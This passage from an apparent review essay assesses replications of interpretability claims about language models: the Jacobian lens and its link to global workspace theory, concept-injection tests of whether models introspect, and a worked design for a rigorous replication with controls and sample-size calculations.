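Nanda concludes that the core claims replicate, but the table supports this better for the methodological claim than for the scientific one. The results on Claude convinced him that a cognitive space exists, and he relies most on those for two-step facts, poetry, arithmetic and a task in which the model repeats or switches a choice. Of the first three, two failed on Qwen, and the third result there does not show that the model uses the intermediate. Swapping the answer worked better throughout than swapping the intermediate, so the intermediate's direction may simply contain some of the answer. The timing of the two swaps had made this unlikely for Claude. The clearest success was the multilingual experiment, which Nanda found only mildly interesting in the original paper. The same word in two languages may have similar directions for reasons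 unrelated to a shared workspace.

None of this refutes the claim about Claude, and the successes make it unlikely that the team's lens was simply broken. But Nanda's explanations for the failures are untested. One possible cause is the vocabulary. He mentions that many models split numbers into single digits, and if Qwen does this, its lens has no vector for "21" and could not show 21 as a step in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. One could check this by looking for the intermediate results without the lens, using average differences between activations. Gurnee and colleagues did this on Claude Opus 4.5 and found the steps at the same depths as with the lens. If the averages revealed the steps in Qwen too, the lens would have missed them; if not, Qwen might solve such problems in another way.

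After seeing poor scores, the team decided that its test of associations was too strict. The team may well be right, but someone with less faith in the lens could have called the same result a failure, which is why it helps to fix the criteria in advance.

The lens was easy to rebuild. For each text, fitting it takes one backward pass (a computation of how the output depends on earlier values) per dimension of the residual stream. Nanda reports that ten texts worked almost as well as a thousand in Anthropic's comparisons, and that a coding agent rebuilt the lens fairly well from the paper alone. His team also fitted a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four texts and eight graphics processors, though they did not check it thoroughly.

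The team also found that Qwen's single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean" appeared in the lens when a sentence was ambiguous, for example a line of verse that could have been prose. The paper had not reported this. Steering against these tokens made Qwen miss puns and stop rhyming more often, but removing them had little effect. The team calls the result preliminary, and they had selected the prompts because the tokens were prominent there.

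### A reimplementation on smaller models

*JLence* is a public repository whose author rebuilt the lens on a Mac and tested it on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. The author worked from a description of the method in a post by Nikolenko rather than from Anthropic's code, so errors in the official code are unlikely to have carried over, though a misunderstanding in the post could have.

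According to the README, five of six headline findings reproduced. The first of the five is about whether the program works correctly. The author checked, for instance, that the lens at the last layer gives exactly the model's own scores, and that the computed Jacobian agrees to within about 2 percent with the effect of small changes to the activations. These checks are valuable, and few repositories include them, but they are not evidence about what happens inside a language model. Excluding this finding, four of five reproduced.

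One success used a sentence about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. In the larger Gemma model, "Paris" reached the top of the Jacobian lens at layer 25 of 42, with "France" close behind, but did not reach the top of the logit lens until layer 31. The Jacobian lens had a similar lead in the other models. A second test measured how often the lens's top word matched the word the model went on to predict. At layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the match was 11 percent for the Jacobian lens and 3 percent for the logit lens. In the smallest Qwen model, the logit lens did as well or better in the middle layers. A third set of results compares one-word answers with lens readings. When one Qwen model was asked who it was, its answer was "AI" while the lens showed "assistant". The author calls these comparisons anecdotal. All three results are about reading activations,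 so they support the methodological claim but do not show that the models use what the lens finds.

The remaining success was a swap of "France" for "China", which changed the models' answers about capital, language, continent and currency together. The author applied the same swap to a question about Germany, whose answer should not have changed. It stayed the same in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, where the swap had worked best, the probability of "Berlin" was 58 percent before the swap, and afterward the model answered "Beijing" with a probability of 72 percent. The author concludes that the edit turns European countries into China in this model. The edit is therefore not specific to France there, and without the question about Germany, this would have looked like the strongest result in the repository.

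### Whether the ablation was selective

Selectivity, the claim that flexible tasks need the J-space and automatic ones don't, was the finding that did not reproduce. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed which language the models said a passage was in, as it had in Claude. But the models also continued the passage in French, whereas Claude had continued in Spanish.

The author of *JLence* also tried ablation in two ways. The version closer to the paper removed the most active J-lens vectors at each position while a Qwen model wrote its answer. Reasoning did not collapse, and removing random directions did at least as much damage. The README describes this outcome without giving figures. The other version removed the same 40 directions everywhere in layers 15 to 32 of Gemma-2-9b-it, the chat version of the 9-billion-parameter model. The author found the directions with a standard method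 for summarising many vectors by a few (singular value decomposition), and compared them with an equally large random set. The README gives the drops in percent, treated here as percentage points:

| | J-space directions removed | Random directions removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in multi-step reasoning | 35.6 | 31.8 | 3.8 |
| Drop in automatic tasks | 17.4 | 42.9 | −25.5 |
| Reasoning drop minus automatic drop | 18.2 | −11.1 | 29.3 |

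Testing whether the ablation was selective requires all four numbers, because selectivity concerns two kinds of task. The author compares only the two drops in reasoning, finds them indistinguishable, and concludes that the ablation was not selective, which is reasonable on the first row alone. But removing the J-space directions hurt reasoning 18.2 points more than automatic tasks, while removing random directions hurt reasoning 11.1 points less. These two gaps differ by 29.3 points in the direction the paper predicts.

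Without error bars, this doesn't establish selectivity either. If each of the four scores after ablation is the share of correct answers on 20 questions, and is near 50 percent, its standard error is about 11 points. The combined figure of 29.3 then has a standard error of about 22 points, so chance could easily have produced it. With 100 questions per score, the combined standard error would be about 10 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The control also used only one random set of directions, which may have been unusually harmful to automatic tasks. More questions wouldn't solve that problem, but repeating the control with 20 or more random sets would show how unusual a drop of 42.9 points is.

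Even a precise result would be weak evidence about the claim for Claude, because Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions anew at each position, while the second *JLence* experiment used a fixed set. *JLence* suggests that selectivity appears only in much larger models. This may be right, but so far it is only an explanation offered after the failure. To test it, someone would have to predict the model size at which the effect should appear before running the experiment. Qwen 3.6 27B would be a natural model to try next, since Nanda's list of experiments on it did not include the ablation.

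### Ignition and capacity

The philosophical claim depends on which properties a global workspace is supposed to have. Dehaene and Naccache call the J-space a landmark for consciousness research but name two properties that need more evidence.

One is ignition, a jump in activity across many brain regions to a sustained state, which happens about a quarter of a second after a stimulus strong enough for a person to become aware of it. A stimulus exactly at the threshold sometimes causes the jump and sometimes doesn't, so the responses fall into two separate groups. In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache wrote that the paper had not shown anything like this, and proposed presenting stimuli of graded strength to a model.

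Gurnee and colleagues added a version of this test. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]", they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, (1 − α)e_B + αe_A, and raised α from 0 to 1. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other. From about 38 percent of the way through the network, where they had already placed the start of the workspace, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly. At the point of greatest ambiguity, the responses to different sentences fell into two groups.

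The theory predicted this pattern before anyone looked for it, which makes it better evidence than a resemblance noticed afterwards. But the abrupt switch occurred in the activation as a whole, and the J-space part only became sharp somewhat sooner. Any network that has to determine which country a sentence is about might switch this way, with or without a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache kept their heading that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

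The other property is limited capacity. People can hold about three or four items in working memory, while the J-space typically has about 25 active vectors. That count may overstate the number of ideas, since several vectors can belong to one idea. When Claude read a list of animals, the lens soon showed nearly all of them, including ones Claude had not reached yet. When it read unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache take this to mean that the J-space holds a small number of coherent ideas. Butlin et al. point out that the count may also be too low, since a concept with no single-token name may be in the workspace without being counted.

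Another test that Dehaene and Naccache proposed gave a more distinctive result. Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was told either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected how well Claude named the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different one. Removing "France" from later layers made that answer less likely under both instructions. A general disruption of the model would not easily produce this pattern, and the experiment is simple enough for outsiders to try on an open model.

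### Modules, broadcast and experience

Butlin and his co-authors compare the findings with four conditions from global workspace theory: specialised modules that work in parallel, a bottleneck of limited capacity, broadcast of the workspace's contents to all the modules, and selection of new contents that depends on the current ones. The lack of evidence for modules also affects the third condition, because if a model consists of many overlapping circuits instead, it is unclear what broadcasting to all of them would mean.

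Gurnee and colleagues use "broadcast" in a looser sense. In the workspace layers, the parts of the network that process each token amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. A small group of attention heads also copies J-lens vectors from one position to another. When the researchers disabled the top 1 percent of these heads, 67 percent of the lens's top 25 words remained at the most affected layers, compared with 86 percent when they disabled random heads. The model's predicted next word changed at 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for random heads. The heads seem to affect the lens's top words much more than the model's next-word predictions.

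Butlin and his co-authors are not convinced that this reveals a single mechanism. The lens selects directions that have large effects on later output, so their unusually wide influence could be a result of the selection, and each direction might act through a separate mechanism. The paper's comparison directions, such as random ones and the outputs of single neurons, were not chosen for their influence. A fairer test would compare J-lens vectors with directions that affect the output just as strongly but do not correspond to words. If the J-lens vectors still had wider influence, the claim that they share a broadcast system would be much stronger.

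The same commentators explain why even a perfect match with the theory might not show that Claude has experiences. Scientists developed global workspace theory mainly by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people. Both occur in a living brain that regulates a body, so the theory could leave out these conditions even if experience depends on them. Language models lack these conditions. Butlin and his co-authors think the findings justify a modest increase in the probability that language models have experiences, and they recommend studying next whether anything in these models feels good or bad to them.

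## Detecting injected concepts: an effect that replicates and a reading in dispute

In October 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude models can sometimes notice when a researcher adds a concept to their activations. Outsiders have tested this claim much more thoroughly than the later workspace claim. Several teams have found a similar effect in open models, but they disagree about whether it amounts to introspection.

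Their disagreement is about construct validity, or whether a test measures the quality it is named for. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic account in 1955, for qualities such as anxiety that no single observation defines. Researchers need a theory that connects the quality with things they can observe, and they validate a test by checking the theory's predictions about its scores. For example, people should score higher on an anxiety questionnaire before an operation than on an ordinary day. If people who agree with every statement also get high scores, the questionnaire partly measures a habit of agreeing, and replicating the scores would not fix this.

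### Lindsey's experiment

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, called his method concept injection. It is a form of steering in which the researcher also asks the model about the intervention. His main experiment had four steps:

1. Build a vector for each of 50 concepts. For "bread", he recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words.
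2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before this question until the end of the answer, add a multiple of the vector to the activations at one layer.
4. Have another model grade the answer. A success is a coherent answer that claims an injected thought and names the right concept or a close relative. The claim must come before the concept or together with it, so "Bread. Oh, that must be the injected thought" fails.

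Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the best of the Claude models Lindsey tested, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. Without injection, the production models made no false claims of detection in 100 trials. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength, so a rate of 20 percent has a margin of error of about 11 points, and choosing the best combination probably inflates the rate slightly. The difference from zero is still far too large to be chance.

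He counts a model's description of its own state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: it depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: this influence does not run through text the model has already written. A model could infer from its own repeated mentions of bread that something is wrong, but so could any reader.
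- Metacognitive representation: the model registers internally that it is in the state, and its description draws on this.

The last criterion excludes cases such as a model being stimulated to say "love" when asked what it is thinking about. Its answer, "I am thinking about love", is true, but nothing in the model may have registered the thought before it produced the word. Answering whether there is an injected thought is supposed to require more, because a "bread" vector has no obvious connection with the answer "yes". Lindsey calls this indirect evidence and says he did not demonstrate metacognitive representations directly.

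Two of his side experiments suggest that noticing an injection and naming its content are separate abilities. In one, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials with random vectors, which stood for no concept but were as long as a concept vector at strength 8. In the other, reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at a suitable strength, although a reversed "bread" vector has no obvious meaning and the words the model named followed no clear pattern.

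### Replications in open models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They built on a public reimplementation by Neev Parikh and used 821 concepts, including Lindsey's 50. Their main experiment had 61,575 injection trials on Qwen and 26,272 on Llama. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 3.6 to 53.9 percent of its answers and named the right concept in 1.3 to 13.9 percent. For Llama, the ranges were 4.3 to 31.7 percent and 0.7 to 12.9 percent. Neither model claimed to detect a thought in the trials without injection, of which there were 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

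These rates are not directly comparable with Claude's 20 percent, because Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent answers out of the total. If 100 injections produce 40 coherent answers and 12 of those report a thought, their method gives a rate of 30 percent, while counting every trial gives 12 percent. They also told the grader to be very lenient about the concept, for instance by accepting "hamburger" for "food".

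Even with lenient grading, the models were much better at detecting an injected concept than at naming it. At the layer where Qwen claimed detection most often, it named the right concept in at most about a quarter of its claims. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model with access to the injected content should make wrong guesses related to it, and that these were unrelated. This part of the argument is weaker than it looks because the grader counted related guesses as correct, so only unrelated ones could be marked wrong. The number of wrong guesses and the high share that were "apple" are better evidence.

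Three further experiments more directly separated detecting an injection from naming the concept. In one, the researchers put the concept word into the conversation before the question, as if the model had said it. This raised correct naming in Qwen by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4, and Qwen still never claimed to detect an injection when there was none. In another, they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Detection barely changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection had been in a middle or late layer. In the third, wrong guesses appeared around the twelfth word of an answer, while correct ones came later, around the 43rd word for one of the layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and that continued steering eventually makes them say the right word.

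Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, removed the injection even earlier. They injected a concept into the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder only while it processed a first exchange, whose text they had fixed in advance, and removed it before asking the question. A transformer stores intermediate results for the tokens it has processed and uses them when it processes later ones. Because the injection had not affected the text and was no longer active when the model answered, any information about it had to come from these stored results.

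The researchers measured the probability of "yes" as the next token instead of sampling answers. With a plain prompt, injection raised it from 0.2 to 0.3 percent, so someone who sampled a hundred answers would probably have seen no effect. They then added a document that explained how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones and quoted the summary of Lindsey's paper. With this document, injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 percent. Using the logit lens, they found a strong "yes" signal in the middle and late layers that mostly disappeared in the last two or three layers.

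No single prompt can measure this ability. The researchers tried 24 combinations of question and background text on Qwen. Accuracy was highest, at 84 percent where guessing gives 50, when a vague question about whether any concept seemed salient followed meaningless filler text. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell from 75.2 to 37.9 percent when it was given the document that had helped Qwen.

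### Two studies of Llama 3.1 405B

The failed replication mentioned earlier, which its author posted on a forum, used Llama 3.1 405B, the same model Lederman and Mahowald used. Its main result was zero successes.

| | Lederman and Mahowald | Forum study |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 821 | 2 (love, and text in capitals) |
| Injection trials | 26,272 | 400 in the main test |
| Layers, out of 126 | 20 to 90, in steps of 10 | 84 in the main test, then 70, 90 and 100 |
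| Answers in the total | Coherent answers only | All answers |
| Success | Claiming an injected thought, with a separate, lenient score for naming it | Meeting all four of Lindsey's criteria at once |
| False claims without injection | 0 of 50 | 0 of 80 |
| Result | 4.3 to 31.7 percent for claiming, 0.7 to 12.9 percent for naming | 0 of 400 |

The results conflict less than the headline findings suggest. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests, Llama did best at layer 30, about a quarter of the way through the network. The forum study tested injection about two thirds of the way through, because it had worked best there in Claude. Lederman and Mahowald also found little at that depth: only 4.3 percent of coherent answers claimed an injected thought at layer 70, and only 0.7 percent named the right concept at layer 80. If the true success rate in the forum study had been 0.7 percent, the chance of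 no successes in 400 trials would have been about 6 percent. The forum study's stricter grading and inclusion of incoherent answers make zero successes more likely.

The forum study also tested only two concepts, and detection rates can differ greatly between concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found rates of 97 percent for "trees" and 0 percent for "monuments" in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The forum study's author also compressed the model's weights to eight bits each to afford the computing time, and acknowledges that this could have caused the failure.

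The author tentatively suggests that introspection depends on Anthropic's particular post-training. In the study, Llama failed a strict test with two concepts at the layers tried. But Qwen and Gemma, which Anthropic did not train, also report injections without false claims, so the suggestion could hold only for the stricter task of both noticing an injected concept and naming it in a coherent answer.

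### A push towards "yes"

Injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Claude did not say "yes" more often. Lederman and Mahowald repeated this test and found hardly any effect on most of the questions. One exception was the question of whether Qwen had a special interest in fruits, to which it said "yes" in 22.7 percent of the injected trials. This may be related to its tendency to say "apple".

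Questions with such obvious answers are a weak control, though. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, injection with the informative document multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 82. If the odds rose by the same factor on a factual question for which "yes" had a probability of one in a million, the probability would reach only about 0.008 percent, and the model would still answer "no". A fairer test would use questions about which the model is less certain, or compare the change in the odds.

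Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included some questions of the first kind, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points on these confusing questions, compared with 39.1 points on the question about injection. With several of the prompts, the probability changed more on the confusing questions than on the question about injection.

Studies differ on whether injection raises the odds of "yes" more for the introspective question than for unrelated ones. According to Macar and colleagues, Victor Godet found that injection pushed a Mistral model towards "yes" about equally on both. He also found that the model did better than chance at a detection task without yes-or-no answers. A forum study of 14 open models found no advantage for the introspective question on average, but large differences in both directions between models. It also found that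 injection made confident answers less certain, whether "yes" or "no". In Lederman and Mahowald's two models, the logit lens showed the ratio of "yes" to "no" rising for the introspective question and staying level or falling at most layers for unrelated ones.

Lederman and Mahowald wrote control questions that resemble the original prompt much more closely. They told Qwen that they might give it the feeling of having hands, or that Donald Trump might be injecting thoughts into a cow, and then asked whether this was happening. At layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen claimed to feel hands in 29 percent of coherent answers and said "yes" about the cow in 16.3 percent. It claimed to have an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims. Qwen may really detect some injections, but a good part of the raw detection rate may come from the wording of the prompt.

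In another control, the researchers injected a concept into Qwen and asked it whether a different model had received one. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, yet at many layers it said "yes" about as often as it did for itself. At early layers it said "yes" much less often about the other model, and an earlier version of the paper interpreted this gap as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. But the prompt about the other model was much longer, and Qwen's detection rate for itself also fell when that prompt was equally long. With a short prompt about another model, the gap shrank but often remained. Lederman and Mahowald say they have lost confidence in their earlier interpretation.

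### Disturbance, naming and bypassing

A model might also report an injection because the injection disrupted its processing, regardless of the concept injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested this by injecting random noise of the same size as their concept vectors, and the noise had almost no effect. So the model was not reacting to just any disturbance of that size, though it could still have been reacting to a broad class of unusual activations.

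Whether such a reaction is introspection depends on the definition. Lindsey proposed an anomaly detector as one possible mechanism, and he allows a metacognitive representation to record only that a thought is unusual in its context. Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel require more. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' summary of that work, models that pass the detection test cannot reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matching change to their input text. The models may therefore detect that something is odd without detecting that it is inside them. Consistent with this, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that Qwen did about equally well when they falsely told it in the prompt that researchers had retrained its weights.

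Correct naming is easier to explain without introspection, because steering towards "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ruled out this simplest explanation by removing the injection and then asking Qwen to pick the concept from a shuffled, numbered list, since steering towards "death" does not favour any particular number. In the late layers, with the best prompt, the logit lens showed the right number 89 percent of the time for "death" and 99.9 percent for "programming", but never for "cats" or "bread". Across all nine concepts, the predictions carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, compared with 3.17 for perfect identification and 0 for guessing.

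This shows that Qwen retains information about the concept and can use it to select a number. Lederman and Mahowald object that an effect of steering can persist without the model recognising it as an injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and their own data support it, since detection was at chance with the prompts that preserved the most information about the concept.

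Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett describe a more general worry, which they call causal bypassing. An intervention may cause both a state and an accurate report of that state, without the state causing the report. In the example with "love", the stimulation produces the word directly, so the model would give the same answer whether or not it used information about its own state. According to Macar and colleagues, Morris and Plunkett consider the detection part of Lindsey's experiment the strongest existing test against bypassing, because a vector for "bread" is not directly connected to the idea of an injection. But if the vector made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, that would also be bypassing, so researchers have to find out how the vector leads to the answer.

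### The mechanism in Gemma 3

Macar and colleagues used 500 concepts to trace how injecting a concept into Gemma 3 27B leads the model to report an injection. Lindsey co-authored the study, so it is not independent of the original laboratory, but the weights and code are public. They used transcoders, which break the computation within a layer into features, much as sparse autoencoders break up an activation.

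The researchers found a group of features, which they call gates, that push Gemma towards answering "no" when there is no injection. An injected concept activates some features from a very large pool in the layers just after the injection, and these suppress the gates. When they set the gates back to their normal values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the suppressed values into runs without an injection, Gemma claimed an injected thought in up to 25.1 percent of trials.

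Naming the concept relied much less on the gates. The researchers began Gemma's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, then let it supply the concept. Gemma succeeded 57.7 percent of the time normally and 46.2 percent with the gates reset. This result, from a different method and model, supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of noticing from naming.

The study also tested whether detection comes from a single direction that promotes "yes". Reversing such a direction should promote "no". For 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, the researchers injected both the difference between the two vectors and its reverse. In 23.3 percent of pairs, both injections led Gemma to report a thought, which a single "yes" direction cannot explain. Resetting the features that most strongly promoted "yes" made no meaningful difference.

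These results leave open a subtler version of the same explanation, that injection weakens a general habit of saying "no". Many of the gates respond to text just before or within negative answers to questions of all kinds. If injection also suppresses them when someone asks Gemma whether it feels hands, that suppression would help explain false claims like Qwen's. Measuring the gates while Gemma answers such questions would test this.

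Detection also depends on what a model has learned to say about itself. Before post-training, Gemma claimed an injected thought in about 40 percent of trials, with or without an injection. OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, first distinguished the two kinds of trial after it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. In the finished Gemma model, removing a direction involved in refusing requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent at a moderate injection strength, and false claims from 0 to 7.3 percent. A low detection rate may therefore mean that a model is unlikely to report an injection, even if it carries information about it.

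### Ferrara's package

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, presents an open package for measuring whether models can report changes to their own computation. The package takes a question from an existing benchmark, alters the model's activations while it processes the question, and then asks whether anything changed. It includes three controls:

- Sham runs, in which nothing changes, so a model that always says "yes" gets no credit.
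- Random changes that disturb the model's output as much as the real intervention does. Most studies match random directions only by length, which usually leaves them less disruptive than the real intervention.
- An observer, which is a copy of the model that sees only the visible text. If the observer does as well, the report contains nothing private.

In August 2026, Ferrara reported more than 78,000 measurements on eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. None of the models could distinguish real interventions from sham runs. His main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a real intervention gets a higher detection score than a sham run, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest set of tests, with 11,216 pairs of trials, the AUROC was 0.5007. A statistical test put the models' advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points.

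The failure was not due to a broken set-up. As a positive control, Ferrara trained a Qwen model to report this kind of intervention, and it correctly classified 100 new interventions and 100 sham runs. Probes also detected the intervention from the activations of models that had not been trained to report it, with 95.8 percent accuracy in one model and 75 percent in another.

Still, the result is narrower than the number of measurements suggests. The 11,216 pairs come from only two models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and one of them gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that Ferrara could score. Identical answers always give an AUROC of 0.5, which makes the estimate look very precise, but they don't rule out a different result with another prompt. That model's stated confidence did differ between real and sham runs, with an AUROC of 0.647.

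The result also does not contradict the replications of Lindsey's experiment. Ferrara zeroed, rescaled, replaced or added noise to activations, but did not add concept vectors. His models were also much smaller than Qwen3-235B or Llama 3.1 405B, and he required answers in a fixed data format. Macar and colleagues found that a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma, though not in Qwen3-235B.

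The package page, *OWMI*, discloses that the random control matched the real intervention's effect in only one of the eight models. In a second, the control was 41.2 percent too strong, and the other six used random directions of a standard length. The page also corrects an earlier interpretation of the confidence result, that the model knew when its report was right. The report never changed, so it was right exactly when the run was a sham, and the confidence score only distinguished interventions from shams. The package contains the interventions, controls, scoring code and 17 sets of experimental settings, so others could add concept vectors and test larger models with the same controls.

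### What has been tested outside Anthropic

Independent teams have replicated the basic effect. With suitable prompts, some open models report an injected thought much more often when one is present, with few or no false reports otherwise. Lederman and Mahowald found this using their own concepts and controls, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found it when they removed the injection before asking the model about it.

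The stronger claim, that models notice an injected concept and identify it by introspection, has narrowed. In the open models, noticing seems to be mostly a response to something unusual. How often it happens depends heavily on the prompt, and steering can explain much of the correct naming. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' numbered lists are the best evidence that the content is also available to the model, but nobody has shown that a model represents it as its own injected thought.

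Outsiders cannot change Claude's activations, so no one outside Anthropic has tested the results for Claude itself, including the 20 percent success rate and the observation that the two most capable models did best. None of Lindsey's 20 control questions was about thoughts injected into another model, so it is unknown whether Claude would make the same false claims as Qwen.

Another of Lindsey's experiments on Claude may be closer to ordinary introspection, because it concerns the model's earlier intentions. He asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced its answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. If he had injected "bread" into the activations for the sentence, Claude more often said that it had meant the word. Injecting the concept after the forced answer did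 not have a similar effect. Lindsey concludes that Claude checks its answer against what it had earlier been about to say. But the injection could also have made "bread" seem like a natural response to the sentence, and Claude could have judged from that. Using a sentence that suggests bread, without any injection, would show how much of the effect this explains.

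## What an adequate replication would consist of

Suppose a paper claims that a language model M represents X and uses it to do Y. The design below tests an invented example in which M is an open-weight model, X is a country that the prompt describes without naming, and Y is answering a question about that country. When a prompt asks for the currency of the country where Machu Picchu stands, M answers "the sol". The paper reports that swapping the direction for Peru with the direction for Japan changed the answer to "the yen" in 20 percent of trials, while swapping random directions did so in 5 percent.

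### The claim and the criteria

The team first writes down the claim and its scope: "At layer 30 of M, the published method finds a direction for the country, and M uses it to answer English questions about the currency, capital and official language of countries that the prompt does not name." A claim that M "understands geography" would be useless because no result could contradict it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. The team's claim is causal because it is about what M uses.

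Next the team decides how to score an answer and which results will count as success or failure. Country names are easy to score, because a program can compare each answer with a list of accepted ones. If scoring required judgement, the graders should not know which answers came from control runs. The choice of measure also matters, because Lan and colleagues warn that switching from raw scores to probabilities can change which components of a network seem important.

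The original difference was 15 percentage points. Suppose the team decides that a difference below 10 points would be too small to support the claim. For each control, it will compute the difference in success rates with a 95 percent confidence interval, and the verdict follows from where the interval lies:

- Entirely above zero and reaching 10 points or more: success against that control.
- Entirely above zero but below 10 points: a real effect, smaller than claimed.
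- Reaching zero or below, but not 10 points: failure.
- Containing both zero and 10 points: inconclusive.

The claim passes only if the swap succeeds against every control.

The team chooses the layer and swap strength using countries that are not in the test, then keeps both fixed for the test. Otherwise luck could inflate the result, as it does when researchers publish only the results from the best of many sets of prompts.

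The team then preregisters the plan before the main run. After their own replication crisis, psychologists adopted a stricter version called the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result.

### Models and code

Since the claim is about M, the team has to test M. It also tests a model N from another developer to find out whether the effect is specific to M. N must be able to answer the questions unaided, because the team can't study how N retrieves Peru's currency if N can't name it. If the method reads single tokens, the country names must also be single tokens in N's vocabulary. The team states in its plan, before testing, whether failing to find the effect in N would count against the claim.

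One programmer implements the method from the published description without having seen the original package. A colleague runs the original package, and the two share no code. When the description is ambiguous, the programmer writes down the question before asking the authors, so that readers can see what the paper left out.

The two programs then process the same 20 prompts, and the team compares their results at each step: the tokens, the activation at layer 30, the directions for the two countries, the activation after the swap, and the final scores. The first step where the results differ shows where to look for the mistake. Comparing only the final answers could miss an error that rarely changes the top answer. Both programs also process an artificial activation with known amounts of "Peru" and "Japan", which the swap should exchange. This can expose an error that both programs share.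 The team resolves any disagreement before it runs the main experiment.

### Prompts and controls

Someone who knows the claim but has not seen M's answers writes new prompts. A trial counts only if M answers the unmodified question correctly. If M does so 70 percent of the time, the writer must write 600 prompts to get 420 usable ones, and the report lists the 180 excluded prompts.

The positive control replaces the whole activation h on the Peru prompt with the activation h′ from a matching prompt about Japan. At a suitable layer and position, this should usually produce "the yen", and the plan might require it in at least 80 percent of trials. The team also runs a weaker version that replaces h with h + β(h′ − h). To make this about as strong as the claimed effect, they lower β on the pilot countries until the answer changes in about 20 percent of trials. The full analysis must then detect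 the weaker effect on other countries. If either version fails, the team fixes the set-up or reports that it could not test the claim.

Three controls use the same scoring as the real swap:

- Random directions. The team chooses ones that disturb M's output as much as the real swap does.
- The wrong country. The team swaps "Peru" for "Japan" while M answers a question about Kenya, whose answer should not change.
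- The rival explanation. The direction for Japan might contain only a general association with Japanese things. The team therefore swaps "Lima" for "Tokyo" while M answers the question about currency. If this produces "the yen" as often as swapping the countries does, the result does not show that M uses the country as such.

To test whether M's training is what makes the country decodable, the team runs the same decoding method on randomised copies of M. With 100 copies, p is still below 0.05 if up to four of them score higher than the trained model.

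*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests a less demanding control, randomly rotating the activations. This is a useful control for a fixed lens, because it scrambles the lens's output, but not for a linear probe, which does just as well when trained afresh on the rotated activations.

### How many trials

The number of trials per arm (the real swap is one arm and each control is another) depends on the two success rates, p₁ and p₂, and their average, p̄:

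n = (1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and 0.84 to 80 percent power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 20 and 5 percent, n is about 75. A common correction for small samples raises it to 88.

The formula assumes independent trials, but ten prompts about Peru all use the same direction, so they tend to succeed or fail together depending on how well that direction was fitted. A correlation ρ measures this tendency, from 0 if trials about the same country are no more alike than trials about different countries to 1 if they always agree. With m trials per country, the required number of trials is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten trials per country and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so each arm needs about 280 trials from 28 countries. Using the same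 countries in every arm may cancel some of this variation, in which case 280 is more than necessary.

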